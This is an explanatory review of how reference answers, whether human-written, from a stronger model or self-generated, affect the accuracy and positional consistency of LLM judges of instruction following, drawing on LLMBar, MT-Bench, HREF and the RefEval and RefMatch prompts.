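# Reference answers for AI judges of instruction following: human-written and self-generated

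## What a reference adds to a judge, and how the effect is tested

LLM-as-a-judge means using a large language model to evaluate text written by other language models. Developers use such judges to compare chat assistants and to label the preference data used to train new ones, mostly because human evaluation is slow and expensive. A judge may assess many qualities of an output, such as factual accuracy, safety and tone. Instruction adherence covers only whether the output does what the instruction asked, regardless of how polished it is. Judges tend to prefer an off-instruction output, which looks good but departs from the instruction, to a plain one that complies. One proposed remedy is to show the judge a reference, an answer to the same instruction that helps the judge compare the outputs but is not one of them.

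### Judging with and without a reference

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two basic forms of judging. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, which many later papers call pointwise judging, it receives one answer and gives it a score. Pairwise judging takes many calls when there are many answers, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers to each of 60,000 instructions and had a judge compare every pair, making ten comparisons per instruction and 600,000 in all. Scoring each answer once would have taken 300,000 calls.

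Pointwise scores can be too coarse to separate two similar answers, and they shift more than pairwise judgments when the judge model changes. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, had ChatGPT score outputs from 0 to 9 on LLMBar, their benchmark for judges. With a plain prompt, it gave both outputs of a pair the same score in 41% to 54% of cases, depending on the subset. GPT-4 tied less often, and its average accuracy was 77.2% whether it scored the outputs separately or compared them (counting a tie as half right). Most experiments with references still use pairs, partly because human labels usually record which of two outputs is better rather than an absolute score.

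The plain pairwise prompt of Zeng and colleagues contains a short description of the task, the instruction, and the two outputs, labeled "Output (a)" and "Output (b)". The judge must reply with only one of the labels. This is reference-free judging, because the judge has only the instruction and the outputs to go on. To add a reference, Zeng and colleagues insert another block of text under a heading that attributes it to "a strong AI assistant". The judge still has to decide which output is better for the instruction. The heading doesn't explain how to use the reference, and Shi and colleagues later found that this omission matters a good deal.

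References also differ in who writes them. The benchmark HREF, for instance, supplies human-written responses to its instructions. Shi and colleagues mostly had GPT-4o write references for eleven less capable open models, which then did the judging. Model-written references are cheap. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the 60,000 that they needed for their training experiments for about 40 US dollars. A judge can also write the reference itself before it reads the outputs, or a person can correct a model's draft. Shi and colleagues had people correct some of GPT-4o's references for the harder part of LLMBar.

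A reference written by a person or a stronger model can contain information the judge does not know, such as the right date or the right sum. A reference the judge writes itself adds no such knowledge and is likely to repeat mistakes the judge would make without it. It may still help, because the judge settles on its own answer before seeing the two answers it has to compare.

### From word overlap to a worked answer

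Researchers were checking text against reference answers long before LLM judges existed. BLEU, a 2002 metric for machine translation, counts how many of the word sequences in a candidate also occur in a reference translation. ROUGE, a 2004 metric for summaries, mostly measures how much of the reference appears in the candidate. Both are useful when good answers resemble one another. Zheng and colleagues regard them as ineffective for open-ended questions, where two good answers may share almost no words.

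Shi and colleagues started from the same copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct each time, already fine-tuned on reference answers, and trained it further on preferences from various graders. When the grader was ROUGE scores against the references, the model reached 56.4 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. It reached 67.5 with a judge that had no references and 73.1 with a judge that could see them. About two thirds of the 16.7-point gain over ROUGE therefore came from having a language model read the answers, and about one third from giving it the references.

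Researchers first gave LLM judges references for grading mathematics. Zheng and colleagues had built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and noticed that GPT-4 as a judge sometimes accepted wrong answers to elementary maths problems that it could solve when given the problems alone. They attributed these errors to the answers in the prompt, which misled the judge.

They tested this on ten maths questions, each with an answer from LLaMA-13B and one from Vicuna-13B, presented in both orders, which makes 20 judgments. A failure meant that GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct. With the default prompt, it failed in 14 of 20. When they had it solve the problem before grading, in the same reply, it failed in 6. In many cases GPT-4 had copied the mistake from the answers it was about to grade, because they were already in the prompt. In the last condition, GPT-4 solved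 the problem without seeing the answers, and they then put its solution in the judging prompt as a reference. With this reference, it failed in 3 of 20.

The fall from 14 to 3 is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 6 and 3 could be, because it is only three judgments, and the 20 judgments are not independent, as they come from ten questions. So the experiment gives good evidence that an independent worked answer helps, but only weak evidence that it helps more than having the judge solve the problem with the answers in view.

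### What the reference makes visible

Maths is a convenient case, because a problem usually has one answer and the judge can check each output against it. An instruction to write something has many acceptable answers, and a good output may share no content with the reference at all. Consider this pair, constructed for illustration:

- **Instruction:** Suggest a question that a journalist could ask about the new bridge.
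- **Output A:** When will lorries be able to cross?
- **Output B:** The new bridge is a triumph of modern engineering. It cost 80 million euros, the region and the port authority paid for it in equal parts, and its slender white towers have already become a landmark.
- **Reference:** How much did the new bridge cost, and who paid for it?

Without the reference, the judge compares a curt line with an informative, well-written paragraph, and it might prefer the paragraph. The reference is a question. Output A is on a different topic but is also a question, and seeing the reference makes it hard to miss that Output B is not. The reference adds no information here, since the word "question" was already in the instruction, and a careful judge would not need it. But GPT-4 did not need help with elementary maths either, and the outputs it was judging still misled it.

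The same reference can also mislead a judge. Of its twelve words, eight occur in Output B and none in Output A, so a crude ROUGE-style count would favour Output B. Output B also answers the question in the reference. A judge that treats the reference as content to match, and not as one example of a good response, might therefore prefer the wrong output. We call this effect reference pull, a shift in the verdict towards the output that resembles the reference, whether or not that output follows the instruction better. Testing whether the reference helps or harms more requires pairs for which the right verdict is known.

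### LLMBar: pairs with a right answer

Ordinary human preference data is a poor basis for such a test. Annotators agreed only 66% of the time in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench, according to Zeng and colleagues, and many of the labels reflect little more than taste. For example, one AlpacaFarm instruction requested a question with a yes or no answer. One output was about having lunch and the other about attending a meeting, and the one about lunch was labelled as better. LLMBar excludes such cases. Each of its 419 instructions has two outputs and a label for the one that objectively follows the instruction better.

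The Natural set has 100 pairs drawn from existing preference datasets. Pairs with no objective difference between the outputs were either removed or rewritten until there was one. The Adversarial set has 319 pairs, in which the worse output departs from the instruction but often has the better tone, format or level of detail.

The largest Adversarial subset, Neighbor, has 134 pairs. In each pair, one output is a relatively weak model's answer to an instruction *I*, and the other is a stronger source's answer to a similar but different instruction *I′* from the same dataset. A sentence-embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors, measures how similar every other instruction in the dataset is to *I*. The procedure then chooses as *I′* the most similar instruction below a threshold meant to exclude paraphrases. The weak model is an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B. The answer to *I′* is the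 dataset's own, which comes from text-davinci-003, ChatGPT or a person, depending on the dataset. The judge sees only *I* and the two outputs.

In one pair, *I* is a request to calculate the surface area of a cube with side length 4, and *I′* is a question about how to calculate the surface area of a cube. LLaMA-7B answered 144, which the authors corrected by hand to 96. The other output explains the general method and gives the formula 6*s*², but doesn't give a number. The label favours "96". In a case like this, a reference would help by showing both that the instruction requires a number and what that number is.

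GPTInst (92 pairs) works the same way, except that GPT-4 writes the neighbouring instruction and ChatGPT answers it. For example, an instruction about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" gets a competing output that neatly explains "bigger fish to fry". For GPTOut (47 pairs), GPT-4 received the original instruction and was told to produce an output that looks right but is unhelpful. Asked to make up a nickname for the user, it answered "Nickname". The other output, which first asks for an interesting fact about the user, is labelled as better. A reference that simply supplied a nickname would resemble the output labelled as worse. Because GPT-4 wrote these misleading outputs, it may have an unfair advantage when it judges them. The authors constructed the remaining 46 pairs, the Manual subset, themselves.

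Candidates from the automatic routes also had to be hard to judge. Four ChatGPT-based judges assessed each candidate in both orders, and the authors dropped it if most of the eight verdicts were correct. They then checked the remaining candidates by hand. This filter makes the set useful for telling judges apart, though it puts ChatGPT at a disadvantage. Accuracy on the set measures how well a judge handles misleading examples, so it can't be used to estimate the judge's error rate in everyday use.

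To test whether the labels are objective, Zeng and colleagues had two experts judge each of 80 randomly chosen pairs. The experts were all co-authors who had not helped curate the pairs. They agreed on 18 of 20 Natural pairs and 57 of 60 Adversarial ones, or 94% overall.

### Accuracy and positional agreement

Judges are sensitive to which output comes first, so the judge sees each pair twice, once in each order. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the output that the human label prefers, averaged over the two orders. Positional agreement is the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same after the swap. A judge that always chose the first output would score 50% on accuracy and 0% on agreement. One that always chose the more polished output could have perfect agreement and an accuracy near zero.

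Both patterns occur in practice. Falcon-180B, when it had to reason before its verdict, averaged 51.7% accuracy with 12.0% agreement, so the order of the outputs decided nearly all its verdicts. ChatGPT with the plain prompt had 17.9% accuracy and 73.1% agreement on the Neighbor pairs. These two figures imply that it was right in both orders on only 6 of the 134 pairs, wrong in both orders on 92, and changed its verdict with the order on 36. On most of the subset, then, it consistently chose the output that didn't follow the instruction. High agreement doesn't show that a judge is good, and a reference that raises only agreement may just be making the judge's mistakes more consistent.

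Measuring the effect of a reference means running the same judge on the same pairs with and without one, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. Zeng and colleagues did this with Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model built for pointwise scoring, using references from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 73.5% on the Natural set and from 47.7% to 59.7% on the Adversarial set. The gain was larger on the Adversarial set, where the off-instruction outputs are more likely to mislead the judge, which fits the idea that a reference keeps the judge on the task. However, we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from this effect and how much came from plain facts in the reference, like the 96 for the cube.

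### The room that is left

How much a reference can add depends on how often the judge errs without it. In 2023, GPT-4 with the plain prompt scored 93.5% on the Natural set and 73.1% on the Adversarial set. Judges have since improved, though unevenly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested several model families on all 419 pairs. GLM-5.1 did best, at 90.0%, while the Qwen3 models ranged from below chance to about two thirds correct. *VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned two mid-sized Qwen3 models as judges and tested them on the Adversarial subsets. Ordinary fine-tuning left both below 60%. The paper's own method uses a model's internal activations to estimate how reliable each verdict is, then uses that estimate to guide further training. It did clearly better, but about a third of the verdicts were still wrong.

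| Judge, without a reference | Pairs | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | all 419 | 90.0% | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | all 419 | 67.8% | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | all 419 | 61.7% | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B | all 419 | 46.3% | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | Adversarial | 55.0% to 70.2% | Xu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | Adversarial | 56.1% to 65.0% | Xu and colleagues |
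| GPT-4o | Natural; Adversarial | 97.5%; 84.5% | Shi and colleagues |
| Eleven older open models, average | Natural; Adversarial | 83.1%; 61.7% | Shi and colleagues |

Not all the rows are comparable. The figures for all 419 pairs include the easier Natural set, while Xu and colleagues average the four Adversarial subsets with equal weight, so the 46 Manual pairs count as much as the 134 Neighbor pairs. Yang and colleagues' panel included no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so 90.0% is probably not the best that a judge of 2026 can do. Even capable judges still show order effects. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the better models in the same audit, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the outputs swapped places.

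A reference could correct up to about 135 wrong verdicts for a judge like Qwen3-32B, but only about 42 for GLM-5.1. A few of those 42 may have no settled answer, since the experts disagreed on 6% of the pairs they saw. Correcting eight of them would raise GLM-5.1's accuracy by about two percentage points, which is well within the 95% interval that Yang and colleagues give for it (86.8% to 92.5%). Detecting a gain of that size requires comparing the verdicts on each pair with and without the reference, and probably more than 419 pairs.

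## How the prompt tells the judge to use the reference

A judge can use the reference "How much did the new bridge cost, and who paid for it?" in several ways, depending partly on how the prompt is worded. It can treat the reference as background, which gives some idea of a suitable answer but doesn't decide the verdict. It can use the reference as a standard and check whether each output is also a question. Or it can treat the reference as a target and choose the output that resembles it more.

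Published prompts differ widely in how strictly the judge must follow the reference. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for systems that mark answers against a reference, makes the reference the only standard. Its prompt for maths problems tells the judge to check whether the final result agrees with the reference, and forbids it to verify the answer for itself. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) also has judges score maths solutions against a reference solution, but allows other valid methods. In *AI University* (2025), which describes a learning assistant for engineering students, the judge sees a professor's answer and picks the response closer to it, based only on wording, order of ideas and choice of examples. This may be a fair test of whether a model has learned to answer like the professor, but it would be a poor test of instruction adherence, since a good answer would lose credit for using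 a different example.

An instruction about the reference does not guarantee that the judge will behave as intended. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested three question-answering prompts on GPT-4o, and swapped references still misled the model under all three.

### Four prompts

Shi and colleagues compared four prompts that include a reference, two older ones and two of their own. One of the older prompts, LLMBar-Ref, adds a reference from GPT-4o to the prompt of Zeng and colleagues. The judge has to put precise execution of the instruction before helpfulness, accuracy and detail, and outputs should contain neither more nor less than the instruction requires. The reference comes after the two outputs, and none of the rules mentions it, so the judge gets it only as background.

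The HREF-Ref prompt, from the HREF benchmark, consists mainly of five questions. Three are whether the output follows the instruction, whether its language is natural and whether its facts are right, and the judge should answer these by comparing each output with the reference. The other two are whether the output is helpful and which output the judge likes better, as one might prefer one poem to another.

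RefEval, the main prompt of Shi and colleagues, describes the reference as an effective, factually correct example of successful instruction-following. The judge has to check facts against it, work out why it succeeds, and compare how closely each output matches it. Outputs should be brief unless the instruction asks for an explanation, and the judge should discourage content that goes beyond the reference. The judge's final decision is still which output follows the instruction better.

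With RefMatch, the judge instead picks the output that is more similar to the reference, which the prompt calls the ground truth. But the instruction determines what counts as a match, and shared words or format don't count if the output doesn't do what the instruction requires. A judge that followed these rules would choose the curt Output A in the bridge example. RefMatch therefore defines a match much more carefully than the prompt in *AI University* does, even though both tell the judge to find the closest match.

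### Results with eleven judges

Shi and colleagues tested these prompts on eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using references written by GPT-4o. The models judged 1,385 pairs with human labels from five datasets: the two LLMBar sets, 200 expert comparisons from MT-Bench, 355 pairs from HREF, and 411 from InstruSum, a dataset of summaries written to specific instructions. The average in the last column gives each dataset equal weight, so the 100 Natural pairs count as much as the 411 from InstruSum.

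| Prompt | Natural | Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | HREF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without a reference* | | | | | | |
| LLMBar-Base | 83.1% | 61.7% | 74.6% | 70.2% | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| HREF-Base | 84.1% | 54.0% | 76.5% | 70.8% | 77.3% | 72.5% |
| Ref-Free | 83.4% | 67.8% | 70.9% | 71.0% | 75.4% | 73.7% |
| *With a reference* | | | | | | |
| LLMBar-Ref | 85.5% | 66.3% | 74.5% | 70.7% | 72.8% | 74.0% |
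| HREF-Ref | 85.3% | 62.3% | 76.5% | 70.8% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| RefEval-Rules | 86.2% | 67.2% | 76.0% | 71.8% | 74.9% | 75.2% |
| RefMatch | 84.6% | 74.1% | 76.3% | 72.9% | 80.4% | 77.7% |
| RefEval | 86.8% | 74.9% | 76.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 79.1% |

The paper's main gain is 6.8 percentage points, from 72.3% with LLMBar-Base to 79.1% with RefEval. But these two prompts differ in their wording as well as in the reference, and wording alone can change verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges a pair of prompts with the same meaning, with 20 trials on each of ten questions. On several questions, the majority verdict depended on which prompt the judge received.

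A fair comparison for RefEval is Ref-Free, a prompt by Shi and colleagues that has the same general rules on following the instruction, factual accuracy and brevity, but no reference. RefEval's gain over Ref-Free is 5.4 points. It may be smaller, because the paper's separate figures for the eleven judges average 75.8% with Ref-Free and 80.0% with RefEval, a difference of 4.2 points. The paper doesn't reconcile the two sets of figures, so "four to five points" is a safer summary than 6.8.

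Rewording matters much more on the Adversarial pairs. Accuracy rises from 61.7% with LLMBar-Base to 67.8% with Ref-Free and 74.9% with RefEval, so about 6 of the 13 points come from the new wording alone, and about 7 from the reference together with the instructions for using it.

The older prompts gain less from a reference. On average, LLMBar-Ref is 1.7 points better than LLMBar-Base, and HREF-Ref is 2.3 points better than HREF-Base. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the lack of guidance on how to use the reference. The averages support this explanation, but the results on the Adversarial pairs are less clear. On those pairs, the reference raises accuracy by 8.3 points with the HREF prompt, compared with 7.1 points with RefEval. However, the HREF prompt starts at 54.0%, which is barely better than guessing. The question about taste probably accounts for some of that poor start, because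 the off-instruction outputs are often better written. If so, even a reference with limited guidance can offset part of the harm done by a badly chosen question.

### The reference or the rules about length?

RefEval's success has another possible explanation. The off-instruction outputs in LLMBar often include more detail than the instruction calls for, so a prompt that penalises extra content might do well on them whatever the reference contained.

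The brevity rule can't explain the 7 points by itself, because Ref-Free has the same rule, but it may well explain some of the 6 points from rewording. The new wording raised accuracy on the Adversarial pairs but lowered it by 3.7 points on MT-Bench, where the questions are often open-ended and an expert might reasonably prefer the fuller answer.

The rule against content beyond the reference is a more likely explanation. Ref-Free lacks it, while RefEval and RefMatch, the two best prompts on the Adversarial pairs, both have it. RefEval-Rules, a variant from the same paper, helps test how much the rule matters. It tells the judge to use the reference to understand what a successful answer looks like, but it omits both this rule and the brevity rule. Instead it uses LLMBar's general rule that outputs should contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for. Its accuracy on the Adversarial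 pairs is 67.2%, which is 7.7 points below RefEval and no better than Ref-Free, which uses no reference.

RefEval's advantage over this variant is almost the same on HREF (7.8 points), but less than one point on the Natural pairs and on MT-Bench. More than half of the HREF pairs are classification, extraction or closed question-answering tasks, where a short answer is usually complete. This is roughly the pattern to expect if much of the gain came from penalising surplus content.

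Still, a preference for shorter outputs would not explain all of these results. It should have lowered accuracy on MT-Bench further, but the reference and its instructions raised it from 70.9% to 76.7%. This is likely because the reference shows the judge how much content is appropriate. If GPT-4o's answer to an open-ended question is long, a long output no longer looks excessive. In that case, the rule against surplus content depends on having a reference to compare with, so it makes little sense to credit either one alone.

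RefEval-Rules differs from RefEval in other ways. For instance, it does not tell the judge to check facts against the reference. Testing RefEval without the rule against surplus content, and Ref-Free with a similar rule based on the instruction, would help to isolate the cause. Without those tests, the 7 points can only be attributed to the reference and its instructions together.

A judge can also do better on the Adversarial pairs without a reference. PrePair, which has the judge list the drawbacks of each output separately before comparing them, reached 71.5% on these pairs, well above LLMBar-Ref and HREF-Ref. With the two largest judges, it scored slightly higher than RefEval, at 82.7% against 81.3%. The two separate analyses take more computation per pair, but nobody has to supply a reference.

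### Weaker judges gain more

RefEval helps small judges most. For the six models with at most 9 billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 70.5% with Ref-Free to 77.1% with RefEval. For the two largest, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, it rose from 82.3% to 84.0%. The gains varied a good deal between individual judges.

| Judge | LLMBar-Base | Ref-Free | RefEval | Gain over Ref-Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
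| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 47.0% | 61.2% | 69.6% | +8.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 65.6% | 63.7% | 73.2% | +9.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.0% | 71.8% | 79.4% | +7.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.1% | 72.3% | 77.5% | +5.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 73.5% | 74.5% | 77.4% | +2.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 71.8% | 77.3% | 79.5% | +2.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 82.3% | 80.1% | 84.9% | +4.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.8% | 80.8% | 85.7% | +4.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 81.5% | 83.3% | 82.4% | −0.9 |
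| Qwen-2.5-72B | 79.4% | 83.4% | 84.6% | +1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% | +0.3 |

Shi and colleagues single out Llama-3-8B, which gained 17.4 points over LLMBar-Base, 12.2 of them with the new wording alone. Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed, and Qwen-2.5-14B did slightly worse with the reference than without it, although Shi and colleagues claim in their appendix that every model improved significantly.

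A judge's accuracy without a reference predicts its gain better than its size does. Mistral-Nemo, which gained the most, was one of the two weakest judges even though it is larger than the six smallest models. The two largest judges show the same pattern on the Adversarial pairs. Qwen-2.5-72B started at 71.0% and gained 8.9 points, while Llama-3.1-70B started at 80.3% and gained 2.5. A reference can therefore help a large judge considerably on those pairs, even though averages over easier datasets make the benefit look small. But on MT-Bench, the two large judges together lost 1.6 points.

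Gemma-2-9B's result is perhaps the most useful for anyone who has to run many comparisons. With a reference, it reached 85.7%, about as good as Llama-3.1-70B with one. GPT-4o has to write each instruction's reference only once, and a small model can then make all the comparisons.

### Why matching suits weak judges

RefMatch also helps weak judges, but the advantage disappears as the judge improves. Compared with Ref-Free, it raised average accuracy by 4.1 points for the six small judges and by 0.4 for the two largest. When GPT-4o judged with references it had written itself, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 84.6% with RefMatch but rose to 87.6% with RefEval.

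The likely explanation is that similarity to the reference is an imperfect stand-in for instruction adherence, but easier to judge. To judge adherence directly, a model has to work out what the instruction requires and not be swayed by a polished output. A weak judge often fails at this, so it makes fewer mistakes by comparing each output with a good answer, even though similarity is sometimes misleading. A strong judge has less to gain because its own assessment is usually right, and if it follows the request for similarity closely, it will sometimes reject a good output merely because the reference took a different approach.

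GPT-4o's losses fit this explanation. They were largest on HREF (from 92.8% to 88.8%) and on the Natural pairs (from 96.0% to 92.5%), where its own judgment was already very good. It lost only 1.2 points on the Adversarial pairs and gained slightly on InstruSum. But the Natural loss amounts to only three or four pairs out of 100. GPT-4o's references also gave it no knowledge it didn't already have, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the judge's strength from that of the reference's source. The two models with roughly 70 billion parameters did have references from a stronger writer, and matching still helped them very little, which suggests that the judge's strength explains at least part of the loss.

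### Separate scores and agreement between judges

A reference also helps when judges score each output alone. Shi and colleagues had the judges give each output a score from 1 to 5 and counted the output with the higher score as the winner. With a reference, average accuracy for the eleven judges rose from 67.8% to 73.6%, and on the Adversarial pairs from 65.0% to 71.7%. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 together, overall accuracy rose from 80.0% to 81.7%.

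These gains again partly reflect wording, because the scoring prompt with the reference has RefEval's rules on brevity and surplus content, while the one without has LLMBar's older rules. They should therefore be compared with the headline gain of 6.8 points, not the 5.4 points over Ref-Free. With a reference, scoring outputs separately was about as accurate as comparing them side by side using Ref-Free (73.6% against 73.7%), so the reference only made up for the judge not seeing both outputs together.

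References also made the judges agree with one another more often. On average, two of the eleven judges gave the same verdict on 76.6% of pairs with Ref-Free and 81.4% with RefEval. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a shared basis for the decision. But more accurate judges agree more often anyway, because they give the same verdict whenever both are right. If every judge had the average accuracy and made errors independently, a rise in accuracy from 73.7% to 79.1% would raise agreement from about 61% to 67%. The observed rise of 4.8 points is no larger than that, so it adds little to what the accuracy figures already show.

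The Adversarial pairs had the largest gain in accuracy after HREF, but the smallest gain in agreement, at 2.0 points, possibly because the judges had often agreed on the wrong output without a reference. If a reference corrects only some of those judges, agreement falls. Higher agreement is also not always a good sign, because a bad reference shown to every judge could lead them all to the same mistake.

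### Other comparisons of prompts

In all these experiments, the instructions for using the reference changed along with other parts of the prompt. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, because its prompts with and without a reference share the same general layout. The benchmark tests how well language models help with second-language teaching, and the judge decides whether a response meets one criterion at a time. The prompt with a reference describes it as a guide to what a good response looks like and states that other valid approaches may exist.

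On 48 tasks, three judges agreed with the majority of human raters slightly more often when they had the reference. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.1% for DeepSeek V3.2, from 88.1% to 90.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 86.9% to 88.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The sample is small, but chance is a less likely explanation because all three improved by similar amounts. Shi and colleagues' two largest judges also gained a similar amount, 1.7 points, as one would expect of judges that already do well.

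The effect on consistency was larger for some models. Edgell and colleagues ran the same judgments three times on 76 criteria from five tasks. Kimi K2.5 changed its verdict on 27.6% of the criteria without a reference and 1.3% with one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell from 3.9% to zero. Five tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

Asking for more reasoning did not help. When Edgell and colleagues added worked examples and had the judge write a critique before its verdict, accuracy fell by about 6 points for each of the three judges, even though they still had the reference. The drop was about three times as large as the gain from the reference. The critique and examples were added together, so either could have caused it. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B needed both a reference and a description of what each score means to agree well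 with people. Once they had detailed criteria, step-by-step reasoning added little.

It is less clear how much of the reference a judge needs. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) shortened the references for a small set of questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and then removed them. Accuracy stayed the same with the shortened references and dropped without them. For a factual question, the beginning of the reference may already contain the deciding fact. But when an instruction has several requirements, the part that gets cut might be the only part that shows how to meet one of them.

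Detailed instructions can also make a judge stricter without making it more accurate. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) had ten reasoning models classify 600 question-answer pairs as accurate or not. Design choices rarely changed the judges' accuracy, but detailed prompts reduced their leniency by 28.9 percentage points. In a pairwise comparison, extra strictness may affect both outputs equally and leave the verdict unchanged. When a judge passes or fails each output separately, as in *L2-Bench*, extra strictness can lower the pass rate. A developer who adds a reference and a page of rules to such a judge may mistake that drop for a decline in the model under test.

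## References the judge writes for itself

A judge can write its own reference without a person or a stronger model, which takes one extra generation per instruction. Zeng and colleagues do this in two steps. First, the judge model receives only the instruction and a system prompt (a standing message that sets the model's role) asking for a concise response. Its answer then goes into the comparison prompt as the reference, and the same model decides which of the two outputs is better. The prompt doesn't identify the judge as the reference's author. Its heading attributes the reference to "a strong AI assistant", even when the judge is a weak one.

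The reference depends only on the instruction, so the judge can write it once and reuse it for both presentation orders and any number of outputs. In the training experiments of Shi and colleagues, which needed ten comparisons per instruction, a self-generated reference would have added one generation for every ten verdicts.

### Answering first and reasoning first

With chain-of-thought prompting, the judge also writes something before its verdict, usually a short explanation of which output is better and why. But it has already read both outputs by then. If one is fluent and detailed, the judge may focus on those qualities in its explanation, and its verdict is likely to agree with what it wrote. Zeng and colleagues found that the reasoning often favoured the output with the better superficial quality even more strongly than a bare verdict did. If the judge writes a reference before reading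 the outputs, they can't influence the reference, although they can still sway the comparison afterwards.

Writing its own answer first can make a judge much more accurate. Zeng and colleagues tested judges on two-digit sums in base 9, where 27 + 35 is 63 rather than 62. GPT-4 was right in only 21.3% of its verdicts, and on 72.2% of the pairs it chose the same output whichever was shown first. It therefore preferred the wrong answer most of the time, probably because that answer would be correct in base 10. Chain-of-thought let GPT-4 work out the sum, but accuracy barely changed (22.2%). When GPT-4 wrote its own answer before seeing the outputs, accuracy rose to 93.5%.

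That last figure comes from a combined method, in which the judge also writes up to three questions for checking the outputs. For the instruction "Give three tips for staying healthy", one of GPT-4's questions was whether the output provides exactly three tips. With questions like this, a judge might remember to check the sum, but it still has to work out the result, so the reference probably accounts for most of the gain.

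A self-generated reference can only help if the judge can do the task. With the combined method, Google's PaLM 2 rose from 46.3% to 92.6% on ordinary base-10 sums but fell from 55.6% to 52.8% in base 9, which it probably couldn't do. Oddly, LLaMA-2-70B improved in base 9 but not in base 10. GPT-4's accuracy rose much less on instructions that restrict the wording of the output, from 46.6% to 55.6%. Language models often break such restrictions, so some of GPT-4's references may have too.

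### GPT-4 on the LLMBar pairs

The effect on LLMBar was much smaller. All the prompts in the table below contain Zeng and colleagues' rules on precise execution and extra content. The results are from 2023, so they are mainly of historical interest.

| Pairs | Rules only | Chain-of-thought | Own reference | Own questions and reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 95.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
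| Neighbor | 78.7% | 75.0% | 80.6% | 85.4% |
| GPTInst | 86.4% | 83.2% | 87.5% | 89.7% |
| GPTOut | 77.7% | 74.5% | 77.7% | 72.3% |
| Manual | 80.4% | 73.9% | 84.8% | 83.7% |
| Adversarial average | 80.8% | 76.6% | 82.6% | 82.8% |
| Positional agreement, Adversarial | 91.0% | 87.6% | 88.0% | 88.2% |

Zeng and colleagues report an improvement of around 10 points for GPT-4 with the combined method. Most of it comes from the rules, which alone raised accuracy on the Adversarial pairs from 73.1% to 80.8%. Adding the reference raised it by another 1.8 points, to 82.6%. That is 11 more correct verdicts out of 638, which could easily be chance.

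There was no gain on GPTOut. GPT-4 also wrote the off-instruction outputs in this subset, so its own reference may share some of their faults, such as inventing a nickname straight away.

Positional agreement on the Adversarial pairs fell from 91.0% to 88.0%. Accuracy is an average over the two orders, so an inconsistent pair counts as half right. The published percentages are precise enough to recover the counts. With the rules alone, GPT-4 was right in both orders on 246 of the 319 pairs, wrong in both on 48, and inconsistent on 25. With its own reference, it was again right in both orders on 246, but wrong in both on 37 and inconsistent on 36. The accuracy gain therefore came from a net 11 pairs moving from wrong in both orders to inconsistent. A developer who runs both orders and discards conflicting verdicts would get fewer wrong labels, but no more correct ones.

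When GPT-4 scored each output separately, using a reference answer it had written raised its accuracy on the Adversarial pairs by only 0.7 points, from 80.8% to 81.5%. It also gave both outputs the same score slightly less often.

### Weaker judges

The appendix of the same paper has results for five weaker judges. The last column of the table is the accuracy minus half of the inconsistent share. All figures give the four Adversarial subsets equal weight.

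| Judge | Accuracy: rules only → own reference | Positional agreement | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.8% → 82.6% | 91.0% → 88.0% | 76% → 77% |
| PaLM 2 | 65.2% → 66.3% | 72.1% → 70.1% | 51% → 51% |
| Falcon-180B | 51.4% → 51.0% | 38.2% → 26.5% | 21% → 14% |
| ChatGPT (March 2023) | 40.5% → 42.9% | 50.6% → 37.7% | 16% → 12% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 37.1% → 41.5% | 72.0% → 62.2% | 23% → 23% |
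| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 30.6% → 31.7% | 61.3% → 57.7% | 11% → 11% |

Accuracy rose for five of the six judges, but agreement fell for all six, and no judge was right in both orders noticeably more often. LLaMA-2-70B, which had the largest gain in accuracy, shows why this measure can mislead. A judge that is wrong more often than right can improve its score just by becoming less consistent, because random verdicts would score 50%.

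The effect was more consistent on some subsets than on others. All six judges became more accurate with their own reference on the Neighbor and GPTInst pairs, by an average of 5.4 and 3.0 points respectively. In both of these subsets, the off-instruction output answers a similar but different instruction. On the GPTOut and Manual pairs, some judges improved and others got worse, with an average loss of 0.7 points on each subset.

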